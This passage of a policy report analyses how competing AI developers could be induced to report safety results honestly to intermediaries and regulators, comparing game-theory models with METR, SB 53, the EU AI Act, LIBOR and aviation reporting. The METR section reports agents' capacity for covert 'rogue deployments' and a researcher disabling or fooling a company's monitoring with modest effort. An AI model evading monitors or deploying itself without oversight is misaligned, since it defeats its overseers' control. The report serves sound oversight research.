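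Secrecy can also push developers to race. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each race or hold back while safety research catches up. If a firm's internal capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes it harder for both to keep holding back. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with an illustrative model of three labs. The labs get through a period of rapid AI progress in 18 months when they race, compared with 69 months under a common rule. If every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace.

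If an intermediary reports only to the regulator, developers have less reason to mislead each other about their progress, but any calming effect that openness might have on their rivalry is lost. This arrangement does not reduce a developer's wish to burden a competitor, because the regulator would be the one imposing the burden.

### Agreeing to share, and then telling the truth

Economists began studying information sharing between competitors long before AI companies faced the problem. Most early studies examined whether firms would agree, before seeing their data, to share it. They also assumed that the data could be verified, so firms could not lie about it.

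Whether rival firms share data depends on what the data are about. *Cournot oligopoly with information sharing* (Li, 1985) found that firms choosing how much to produce reveal everything when each firm's information concerns only itself, such as its own costs, and nothing when it concerns something they all face. *Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Gal-Or, 1985) likewise found that firms uncertain about demand share nothing. Xavier Vives reached related results in the same period, and *A General Model of Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Raith, 1993) brought most of this work into one framework.

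*Information sharing in oligopoly*, by Currarini and Feri, explains the reasoning behind Raith's results. When a firm that competes on quantity reveals a fact about the whole market, its rivals also learn about their own prospects and respond in ways that hurt that firm. An agreement under which all firms pool such facts can still raise their profits if their products differ enough. For n firms, product similarity must be below 2/(n + 1), on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The limit is 0.67 for two firms and 0.33 for five.

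This suggests that AI developers may agree more readily to pool their own results than to pool shared facts, but an intermediary can cross-check only the shared facts. Developers that agree to report could still report falsely.

Ziv (1993), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, dropped the assumption that firms cannot lie. As Goltsman and Pavlov (2014) explain in *Communication in Cournot oligopoly*, if competitors believed a firm's announcement about its costs, the firm would claim the lowest possible cost, so that they would expect it to produce a lot and would cut their own output in response. Firms could make their claims credible by wasting money in amounts that depend on what they announce, but Ziv found it much cheaper for them to pay each other instead.

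### Rewarding honesty with information

A mediator can sometimes keep firms honest without payments, by telling them more about their rivals after some reports than after others. Goltsman and Pavlov give an example with two firms selling the same product at a price of 3 minus their total output. Each firm's cost per unit is either 0 or 2, and only that firm knows which. Suppose each has low costs with probability 0.8 and can make at most 0.9 units. A low-cost firm always produces the maximum, while a high-cost firm produces less when it expects its rival to produce more.

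If the firms announce their costs publicly, a high-cost firm gains by claiming low costs, because a high-cost rival will then produce 0.05 units instead of 0.33. Suppose the firms instead report privately to a mediator, which makes an announcement only if both report high costs. A high-cost firm that lies still reduces its rival's expected output, but its lie prevents the announcement, so it has to choose its own output without knowing its rival's.

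| Arrangement | High-cost firm's expected profit if honest | Its expected profit if it claims low costs |
|---|---|---|
| Public announcements | 0.024 | 0.047 |
| Mediator announces only that both costs are high | 0.024 | 0.018 |

A low-cost firm gains nothing from the announcement because it produces 0.9 units regardless, and claiming high costs would only encourage its rival to produce more. Both types therefore report honestly.

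Dai and Merotto show when this kind of reward can work among firms that set prices. In their model, a report affects a firm's profit in two ways. It changes the prices that rivals are expected to charge, and it changes how much the firm learns about those prices before setting its own. The value of what the firm learns is half the variance of the price the mediator recommends to it, so a firm learns nothing from a recommendation that never varies. This value depends on what the firm reported, not on its true situation.

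When firms have private information about their costs, no mediator can achieve anything, whatever the distribution of costs. High-cost firms charge more, and each firm raises its price when it expects its rivals to do so. Firms will therefore follow the mediator's recommendations only if those that report high costs face rivals' prices at least as high, on average, as those that report low costs. But low-cost firms gain most from high rival prices, because they earn more on each customer who switches to them. Firms will therefore report honestly only if those that report low costs face average rival prices at least as high as those that report high costs. Both conditions hold only if every report leads to the same expected rival prices, in which case the mediator tells firms nothing useful. This remains true even if the mediator can pay firms according to their reports.

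Private information about demand is more promising, because a firm with high demand both charges more and gains more from high rival prices. Firms with low demand then have to accept lower rival prices in exchange for information. The mediator can arrange this by sometimes revealing that every firm has reported low demand. Assuming firms never price below cost, the exchange works only if the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average.

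Suppose production costs nothing, average demand at a price of zero is 100, and each rival picks up 40% of the sales a firm loses by raising its price. Dai and Merotto's formula requires the lowest possible demand to be below 23 with two firms and below 9 with three. Adding firms makes information about rivals more valuable, but it increases the gain from manipulating rivals' prices even more.

Public announcements do worse because every firm hears the same messages regardless of what it said. A firm therefore loses no information by exaggerating. As long as prices are above cost, every firm sends the message that leads its rivals to charge the highest prices. A mediator that revealed all the reports to everyone would fail for the same reason.

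### What would have to hold for AI developers

Dai and Merotto's main application is to pricing, and their results carry over to safety reports only if several things are true:

- Developers must have a decision to make after they hear back, such as how long to delay a release.
- Each developer must want to do more of something when its rivals do more of it. This would hold if developers delayed more readily when others did, but not if they took a rival's delay as a chance to get ahead.
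- Their private results must be unrelated. The evidence that models share weaknesses counts against this, although related results also let an intermediary compare reports.
- Developers that want to go further themselves must gain at least as much as the others when rivals go further.

The last condition could easily fail. A developer that has found a serious hazard wants a long delay for its own model, but one that is ready to sell may gain most from its rivals' delays, because it can serve their customers at once. That would be the same conflict as with private costs, and no exchange of unverified reports would work.

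Mediation is more promising for research that benefits everyone. In one of Dai and Merotto's extensions, two firms invest in research that lowers both firms' production costs, and each knows only its own research costs. A mediator can help them coordinate their investments if enough of the benefit spills over and the range of possible research costs is wide enough. Joint work on safeguards might fit this description.

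Firms may be willing to share their results before they know them but unable to share them honestly afterwards. Dai and Merotto show this for cases where higher product quality attracts customers but costs more to provide, which could be true of strong safeguards. With two firms and the same 40% switching rate, sharing is valuable in advance but impossible afterwards when 10% to 33% of quality's effect is on demand and the rest is on cost. An intermediary for such firms would need to secure direct access to their test records before the tests begin.

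### Warnings that rivals distrust

A developer with real evidence of danger may still fail to persuade its competitors. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, considers two labs that each have a private warning system. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Because the labs fear losing their place in the race, they demand so much evidence of danger that even compelling warnings don't lead them to act together. Showing only the most alarming evidence can make matters worse, because the other lab suspects exaggeration.

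A small chance of false warnings can lead a lab to ignore every warning from its rival. Suppose a serious hazard exists with probability 0.1 and a lab that finds one always gives a warning. A lab that finds nothing gives a false warning with probability f, to slow its rival down. After a warning, the rival's probability that the hazard is real is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9f). If the rival acts only when this probability is at least 1/2, it ignores every warning once f exceeds 1/9. If competition raises that threshold to 0.9, the rival ignores them once f exceeds 1/81.

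According to the ICML paper, warnings are most credible when the rival is almost able to verify the evidence itself. Suppose the sender of a false warning gains 1 if the rival believes it and loses 1 if the rival discovers that it is false. The sender then benefits from lying, on average, only if the chance of discovery is below one half. An intermediary could raise that chance by rerunning the test that led to the warning, and the sender would not have to show its model to a competitor.

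### Competitors who train a model together

*Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) studies a similar problem in joint training, where several firms improve a shared model without revealing their data. In the simplest version, each firm sends a server the average of its own data, and the server returns the average of all the reports. AI developers could use the same method to estimate how often a type of attack succeeds.

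Each firm wants an accurate estimate for itself and inaccurate ones for its competitors. It can add random noise to its report and then subtract that noise from the result it gets back, so that only its competitors' estimates become less accurate. As long as competitors give the shared result any weight, the firm always benefits from adding more noise. Dorner and colleagues show that no equilibrium exists in which every firm's distortion is finite.

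Their remedy is to charge each firm C times the squared distance between its report and the average report, and to divide that charge among the other firms. Honest firms break even on average. If a firm's payoff is its competitors' average squared error minus λ times its own, honesty is an equilibrium when

C > 1/((N − 1)² − 1),

where N is the number of firms. The required C is 1/3 for three firms and 1/15 for five. For two firms no charge is large enough, because both reports are always equally far from their average and the payments cancel out. The result for joining is similar. A firm prefers the scheme to working alone if λ exceeds N/(N − 1)², which is 0.75 for three firms and about 0.31 for five.

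The server can also penalise a suspicious report by returning a noisier average to the firm that sent it. Dorner and colleagues originally claimed that strong enough noise would always keep firms honest, but corrected this after finding an error while using a language model to help formalise their proofs. The penalty works only on firms that intend to make some use of the average, because a firm that ignores it entirely does not suffer from the noise and can distort its report without limit.

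In experiments with handwritten characters and Twitter posts, Dorner and colleagues had three participants at a time train a shared model, and some of them added noise to their updates. With a large enough charge, participants did best by adding almost no noise. The theory assumes that all firms' data come from a common source, so honest firms differ only by chance. A developer with a truly unusual result would lose money by reporting it, as it would if developers were paid for matching reports.

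### What a summary gives away

Developers will be reluctant to report if their competitors can work out what they said. Publishing only combined figures offers little protection when there are few developers. If two developers report, one that scored 70 and sees an average of 60 knows that the other scored 50. With three, any two can pool their scores to work out the third developer's. A change in membership can also reveal a developer's score. If four developers average 60 and the average rises to 62 when a fifth joins, the newcomer scored 70.

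Yes-or-no alerts also reveal information about competitors' results. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes an alert that would go off when, for example, the same class of jailbreak succeeds against systems at two or more labs. Suppose each developer's model fails with probability 0.3, independently of the others, and every developer sees whether the alert goes off. The table shows what a developer whose own model has failed can infer about any one competitor.

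| Developers taking part | Probability that a given competitor failed, if the alert goes off | The same probability, if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 59% | 0 |
| 5 | 39% | 0 |
| 10 | 31% | 0 |

The absence of an alert reveals more than an alert does, because a developer that knows it has failed can conclude that no other developer has, however many take part. Raising the threshold to three failures would reveal less. With five developers, the absence of an alert would then lower the probability that a failed developer assigns to each competitor having failed from 30% to 16%. However, a weakness shared by only two developers would no longer trigger the alert. Sending the alert only to the regulator prevents developers from making these inferences until the regulator visibly acts on it.

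### Competition law

Competition authorities also prefer combined figures. Goltsman and Pavlov cite a report on European policy, which allows firms to exchange production and sales data that do not identify individual businesses. The usual reason is that individual figures help a cartel identify which member has broken an agreement. Goltsman and Pavlov add that combining data can also make firms more honest, as in their example, and that exchanging unverified data can make an industry more efficient. They mention the Sugar Institute, a cartel of American refiners between 1928 and 1936, whose confidentiality procedures may have helped keep its members' reports truthful.

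With only a few AI developers, an average may reveal almost as much as the individual figures, so publishing averages would not settle the legal question. The subject of the advice also matters. RealPage's software advised landlords on rents, which they competed on. Dai and Merotto's reward for honesty also helps competitors set their prices, and whenever it works, it can raise every firm's profit. Dai and Merotto do not examine how customers fare.

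An intermediary would run less risk of breaching competition law if it gave developers technical findings, such as a description of an attack and how to block it, and kept prices, customers and release dates out of the exchange. But technical findings give developers less reason to report honestly if they can use the findings without doing so. An intermediary that wanted to offer more, such as telling developers which competitors planned to delay a release, would be wise to get the competition authority's approval first.

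### Developers that stay out

A developer can also decline to take part. Currarini and Feri distinguish two arrangements. In one, a firm receives whatever others disclose even if it discloses nothing. In the other, a firm that withholds its data loses access to everyone else's. The second arrangement gives firms a reason to join, but that reason weakens as others leave.

Suppose five developers each gain 1 for every other member of the pool, and their costs of taking part, such as legal risk and staff time, are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. If all five join, each gains 4, so the developer with a cost of 4.5 leaves. The others then gain only 3, so the one with a cost of 3.5 leaves, and so on until nobody remains. A penalty of just over 0.5 for staying out would keep all five in the pool, because even the developer with the highest cost would then prefer to stay.

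Departures can also make the remaining participants report less honestly. In the pricing example with three firms, communication required the lowest possible demand to be below 9. If one firm stays out, Dai and Merotto's condition for the other two requires it to be below zero, which is impossible, so they can no longer communicate. The absent firm still affects their profits, but the mediator has less information to reward them with. Dai and Merotto mention an Australian case in which one of five large petrol retailers left a price-sharing platform after a legal settlement while the other four kept their access.

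The regulator can draw its own conclusions about developers that stay out. Suppose that joining means accepting tests that reveal whether a model is safe, and that developers know the answer before they decide. Those with unsafe models stay out. Those with safe models join unless they have an innocent reason not to, such as protecting trade secrets. If a share s of them have such a reason and the prior probability of safety is p, the probability that an absent developer's model is safe is

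ps/(ps + 1 − p).

| Share of safe developers with an innocent reason to stay out | Probability that an absent developer's model is safe, if the prior is 0.5 | The same probability, if the prior is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 29% |
| 25% | 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 75% | 43% | 75% |

A regulator that approves at 3/4 would refuse absent developers in every case but the last. In that case, so many safe developers have innocent reasons for staying out that unsafe ones can stay out too and still be approved. Better protection for trade secrets would therefore attract members and also make the remaining absences more suspicious, because it would remove an innocent explanation for them.

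Whether staying out reveals anything about a developer's safety depends on the tests. It reveals nothing if the intermediary only collects unverified reports and developers care only about the regulator's decision, because a rule under which developers report honestly offers safe and unsafe developers the same payoff. It also reveals nothing if developers must decide whether to join before they know their own results. In that case, a regulator with a prior of 0.8 that a model is safe would approve the absent developers' models untested, unless it had made joining a condition of approval.

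## Existing reporting arrangements compared with the theory

In the theory, several developers report privately to an intermediary, which has committed to a known rule and advises a regulator that can act on the advice. No arrangement operating in December 2026 has all of these parts, but several have some. This section compares them by who has committed to anything in advance, what outsiders can check, what consequences a developer faces for a false report, and whether a developer can leave.

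The table gives brief answers for five arrangements: a pilot study by METR; an agreement to share information within the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies; California's law SB 53; the EU's AI Act; and a voluntary accord that six companies signed with President Trump.

| Arrangement | Who has committed | What outsiders can check | Cost of a false report | Can a developer leave? |
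|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot | METR, on what it may disclose | The models, but not everything the companies say about them | Reputation | Yes, silently |
| Frontier Model Forum | Members, by a signed agreement | Attacks that other members can repeat | Standing among members | Yes |
| SB 53 | Developers, to safety policies they write themselves | Little, unless an employee speaks out | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
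| EU AI Act | Developers, to duties set by law | Documents and models, if the EU's AI Office asks for them | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Only by leaving the EU market |
| White House accord | Nobody, in law | Whatever a company shows its auditor | No legal penalty | Yes |

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR studied the AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. It asked whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without any human's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write out before answering. Each also shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report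 for each company, then a public report on the industry after the companies had approved which of their non-public facts it could disclose. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.

METR negotiated the terms with the companies, with help from its lawyers (Neal & Leroy, 2026). The agreements gave no company the right to approve the public report, although some earlier agreements had required METR to submit reports for approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. A company could keep its own facts out of the report but could not veto the conclusions. METR had no fixed formula and describes making judgement calls along the way. In the theory, the regulator can use the intermediary's rule to work out what a recommendation means, whereas METR's readers have to trust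 its judgement.

Much of the evidence did not depend on the companies' claims. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR drew on six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, one of which involved hacking METR's infrastructure. One of its researchers also spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The software would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also covered the researcher's notes.

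Other evidence was soft. The companies said they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible, and METR relied partly on these statements when it found that monitoring the reasoning was likely to work. Companies also reported some incidents privately and could have left out others. METR's account of the agreements mentions no penalty for misleading it.

Any company could leave silently at any point before it approved the release of its non-public information. The report names four companies, and readers cannot tell whether a fifth started and withdrew. To see how this affects what they can infer, suppose 30% of companies have a serious problem that METR would find. Half of those leave after METR finds it, and 5% of the others leave for innocent reasons. Suppose also that, before the report appears, readers think any company has a 20% chance of starting the process,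 whether or not it has a serious problem.

| What readers know about a company | Probability that it has a serious problem |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% |
| The report names it | 18% |
| The report does not name it | 32% |
| It joined publicly and then left | 81% |

A company with bad findings therefore loses almost nothing by leaving silently. If METR had announced the participants at the start, leaving would have looked very suspicious, but fewer companies might have joined. METR says it let companies leave silently because its work depends on good relationships with them.

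Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only when it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It says that, apart from the exceptions it notes, it left out nothing important to those conclusions. Readers who trust METR can therefore accept its overall assessment, but they can infer very little about a particular company, because a missing detail may have been removed by the company or may never have existed. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between companies and dropped some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. A lack of criticism is therefore only weak evidence that a company did well. Some of the removed details supported METR's key claims, so METR had more evidence for them than it published.

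The report informed the public and was not formal advice to a regulator. No approval depended on it, so the companies risked less by being candid than they would when applying for a licence, and their cooperation is weak evidence of how they would behave as applicants. METR says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, and recommends clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

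### Agreements between companies

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under this agreement, information goes to competitors and not to a regulator.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum can easily check a reported attack by trying it on their own models. A company also has a reason to warn the others about an attack that criminals could use against all of them, since a disaster at one company might bring stricter rules for everyone. It has less reason to disclose a weakness that only its own model has. Outsiders cannot see what members share or withhold, and the Forum depends on the companies for funding, so it is not the disinterested intermediary described in the theory. The Forum's *FMF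 Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessments as a complement to the companies' own testing, for use "where appropriate".

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 gives outsiders a more regular role. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that each company commits to four layers of oversight: controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire an auditor by the end of the year. They aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027.

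Under the accord, the auditors will report their findings to the board committees rather than to a regulator. The accord also sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor. With a different auditor at each company, nobody can compare the companies' private claims about a weakness they share. The signatories do plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, which could at least make the audits easier to compare.

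The accord is voluntary, but breaking it could still have legal consequences. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that did not sign. If a model caused harm, an injured party might argue that a careful company would have had the audit.

### State laws in the United States

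California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a policy for managing catastrophic risks and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

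The Office plays part of an intermediary's role because it receives confidential reports from competing companies. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the Office will publish an anonymised yearly summary. But the Office has no rule for turning reports into advice and no licensing decision to make. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises the law for having no dedicated regulator and dispersing its functions.

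The reports may also be hard to compare because, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The definition of an incident also has gaps. It covers a loss of control that results in death or injury, so a model that escapes its test environment without hurting anyone may fall outside that part of the definition.

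The maximum penalty for a materially false statement about compliance is $1 million. Even if the state caught every lie, this fine would not deter a developer that stood to gain more than $1 million. In the earlier audit example, approval was worth $300 million. Damage to the company's reputation may be a stronger deterrent. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, which raises the chance that a lie is discovered.

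Opinions differ on whether this amounts to verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. It defends this approach as a way to gather evidence before legislators fix detailed rules that might prove ineffective. The two papers disagree less about what is missing, since the Carnegie report also says that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents.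 In its view, the state still has to decide how detailed companies' policies should be and how to sort incident reports.

California has since begun to regulate AI auditors through two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law will have to register from January 2029, and auditors can apply for a higher, state-recognised status. Neither law requires developers to have an audit, but a developer that has one can cite it if sued over harm caused by its model, although the audit will not settle the case.

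Voluntary audits have the same weakness as voluntary disclosure, because developers that expect bad results can choose not to be audited. Even when an audit takes place, the regulator may not see the results. State-recognised auditors must file annual reports on their methods, governance and sources of funding, but Mondaq's summary mentions no requirement to include findings about individual models.

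A compulsory system has been proposed in California but is not law. On 18 November, Newsom released recommendations from a group of experts that the state set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, expand incident reporting and have the power to order an emergency shutdown (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

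New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety policies and incident reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws with California's. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois also requires outside audits from 2028, so developers there will not be able to skip an audit they expect to fail. How much the audits reveal will depend on what the auditors can see and who receives their findings.

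Several laws may produce more reports without making them easier to pool. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that US states and other countries disagree about key definitions and which models and companies to cover. A developer could therefore report honestly to two authorities and still give them different accounts of itself.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to providing the regulator in the theory because the authority that receives the reports can act on them. Its strictest duties for general-purpose AI apply to models that may pose "systemic risk", which are presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break them. It can also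 restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market.

A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with the Act. Developers that sign it give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards. They also report incidents by deadlines that range from two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. A company can decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, but the Act still applies to it.

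The AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself, so it does not have to rely on what the developer reports. The law allows fines for incorrect or misleading answers to the Office's formal requests. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €600 million. That would deter a lie worth €300 million to the company only if the chance of being caught and fined the maximum were above one half, but it is a much stronger deterrent than California's $1 million.

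The EU has no separate intermediary. The Commission, through its AI Office, both collects developers' reports and decides how to act on them. It has not committed to a particular response when two developers' reports conflict, so it lacks the threat of automatic refusal that keeps developers honest in the theory. The AI Office could still treat conflicting reports as a reason to test the models.

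### Access, funding and independence

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time, which can make their results less rigorous. The EU's code calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food.

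Companies have reasons to limit evaluators' access, such as protecting trade secrets and preventing model theft. They also worry that poorly designed tests will mislead. OpenAI points out in a post on third-party evaluations that a model's performance depends on the tools and software around it, so a test that treats an advanced model as a simple chatbot can miss what it can do. This is a reason to set standards for evaluators, but also to give them more access, because they cannot reproduce a set-up they have not seen.

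The funding dispute is about whether an auditor can be independent of a company that pays it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, says in CBS News's *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that industry cannot be left to "grade its own homework". The law bars auditors from accepting work when a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Milad Pira, an assistant professor at California State University, Bakersfield, argues in KERO's *California creates independent AI auditors* that the source of the money matters less than whether the auditor can tell the truth without suffering for it.

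METR's experience supports Pira's point. METR credits donors for helping it hire staff, but it also receives model access and computing credits from the companies it assesses. A company could hurt METR by withdrawing that access, even if METR took no fees. METR therefore has the same kind of stake as the platform that wanted the seller's business. A legal right of access would protect an evaluator better than changing who pays it.

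People also move between the companies and the bodies that oversee them. KERO reports that auditors in California must wait 12 months before taking a job with a company they have audited. According to Mondaq, an auditor also cannot assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. The field is small enough that such moves are common. Since working on the Carnegie report, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives SB 53 reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to avoid offending it, though these moves do not show that the report is biased.

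*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* makes a more fundamental objection. It argues that evaluations reverse the burden of proof, because companies may continue until someone else shows that a system is dangerous. In the approval example, the regulator would approve any developer it has heard nothing bad about. The objection applies to that default, not to testing itself. A regulator could use the same evaluations and refuse every model until its developer provides good evidence of safety, though such evidence is hard to produce.

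Even a thorough evaluation may have little effect. In November 2026 the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports published since March 2023. It identified 179 findings of significant risk, and for 154 of them (86%) it found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. Among a broader set of 211 adverse findings, 40 had some documented effect on policy, but only one led to binding action.

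The 86% figure may overstate the share of problems that companies ignored, because the study counted a response only if the company publicly described a specific measure and linked it to the finding. A company that fixed a weakness quietly would count as not having responded. Companies may have good reasons to keep fixes quiet, since announcing one can draw attention to an attack that still works on other models. But an outsider cannot tell a quiet fix from no fix. The study recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, correcting problems and checking the corrections, like those for food, drugs and finance.

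There is only one case of binding action, so current practice also provides limited evidence about how honestly developers report. Developers have less reason to hide adverse findings when these rarely lead to a regulatory decision than they would under a licensing system. An intermediary that gets candid reports now might not get them once its advice determines which models a company can sell.

### LIBOR

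For decades, lenders used the London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) to set interest on loans and other contracts that were eventually worth some $300 trillion. Each working day, a panel of large banks reported the rates they thought they would have to pay to borrow from other banks. When a panel had 16 banks, the calculating agent discarded the four highest and four lowest rates and averaged the other eight.

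LIBOR closely resembled mediated cheap talk. The rule for calculating the rate was public and fixed in advance, but the banks had made no commitment that would make them report honestly. Nobody could check a bank's figure directly, because it described a loan the bank might not have taken out. Many banks also held contracts whose value depended on the rate.

Discarding extreme figures limited a single bank's influence on LIBOR but did not stop it from gaining by misreporting. Suppose the 16 honest figures are evenly spaced from 2.93% to 3.08%, so the middle eight, which are averaged, run from 2.97% to 3.04%. If the bank at 3.04% submits a very low figure instead, that figure is discarded, but 2.96% replaces 3.04% in the average and LIBOR falls by 0.01 percentage points. That is worth $250,000 on $10 billion of three-month contracts. If the bank at 3.03% also submits a very low figure, LIBOR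 falls by 0.02 percentage points in total.

In June 2012 British and American authorities fined Barclays about £290 million for submitting false figures. Its staff had changed some figures to help the bank's traders. During the financial crisis they had also understated its borrowing costs, because each bank's figures were published under its name and a high one would have made Barclays look weak. Other banks later paid larger fines, and investigators found that traders at different banks had worked together. Reformers then told banks to base their figures on real transactions where they could, and delayed publication of individual figures for three months. The last panel of banks, which submitted figures for the dollar, stopped in June 2023. The main replacement for the dollar rate in the United States is calculated from overnight loans.

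A pool of safety results could go wrong in the same ways as LIBOR if developers submitted their own estimates of risk, especially if the public could see who had submitted what. But the comparison has limits. An intermediary can rerun many safety tests, whereas nobody could observe the rate on a loan that never took place. A bank might want LIBOR higher one day and lower the next, while developers seeking approval usually want to look safe. Contracts also used LIBOR directly, whereas a regulator could reject an intermediary's advice if it looked suspicious. Finally, banks submitted figures every day, which gave investigators a long record to search for patterns, but developers release too few major models to provide a comparable record.

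### Safety data in aviation and car-making

In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood how low they could safely fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake, but United had warned only its own pilots. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976.

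NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it has learned. The FAA has committed not to use the reports for enforcement, except when they concern accidents or crimes. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA will usually waive the penalty even if it learns of the violation from another source. The waiver gives pilots a reason to report, but only because radar or an air traffic controller might reveal the mistake anyway.

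Reporting to NASA's scheme is voluntary, so NASA cannot verify every account and warns that the number of reports does not show how often a problem occurs. The scheme is therefore better at discovering hazards than at measuring how common they are. An intermediary for AI developers could collect reports of near misses in the same way, but it would be unwise to treat a low number of reports as grounds for approving an AI model.

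The comparison with pilots is weaker for companies than for their employees. A pilot usually wants to avoid punishment for a mistake, whereas a developer may have hundreds of millions of dollars at stake in a decision. Waiving penalties for a company that knowingly released an unsafe model would remove the deterrent that the EU relies on. It is also easier to keep one of many thousands of pilots anonymous than one of five or six developers.

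Car-makers pool a different kind of data. Since 2018 several of them have worked with the US road-safety regulator in a partnership run by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. The companies tell MITRE which safety equipment is in each vehicle, and MITRE combines this with police crash records. Its 2022 study of 47 million vehicles from eight manufacturers found that automatic emergency braking, together with a warning of a collision ahead, reduced crashes into the vehicle in front by 49%.

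A car-maker would gain little by lying to MITRE about its equipment, because anyone can inspect the car and the police supply the evidence of harm. The partnership therefore avoids most of the problem that the theory tries to solve. An AI intermediary could copy this division by asking developers which safeguards each model has and getting evidence of failures from independent testers and people the models have harmed. But AI has no equivalent of a police crash report for every failure, and developers change their models and safeguards much faster than car-makers replace vehicles. Crash data also accumulate only because crashes are common, whereas a regulator wants to prevent even the first catastrophic AI failure.
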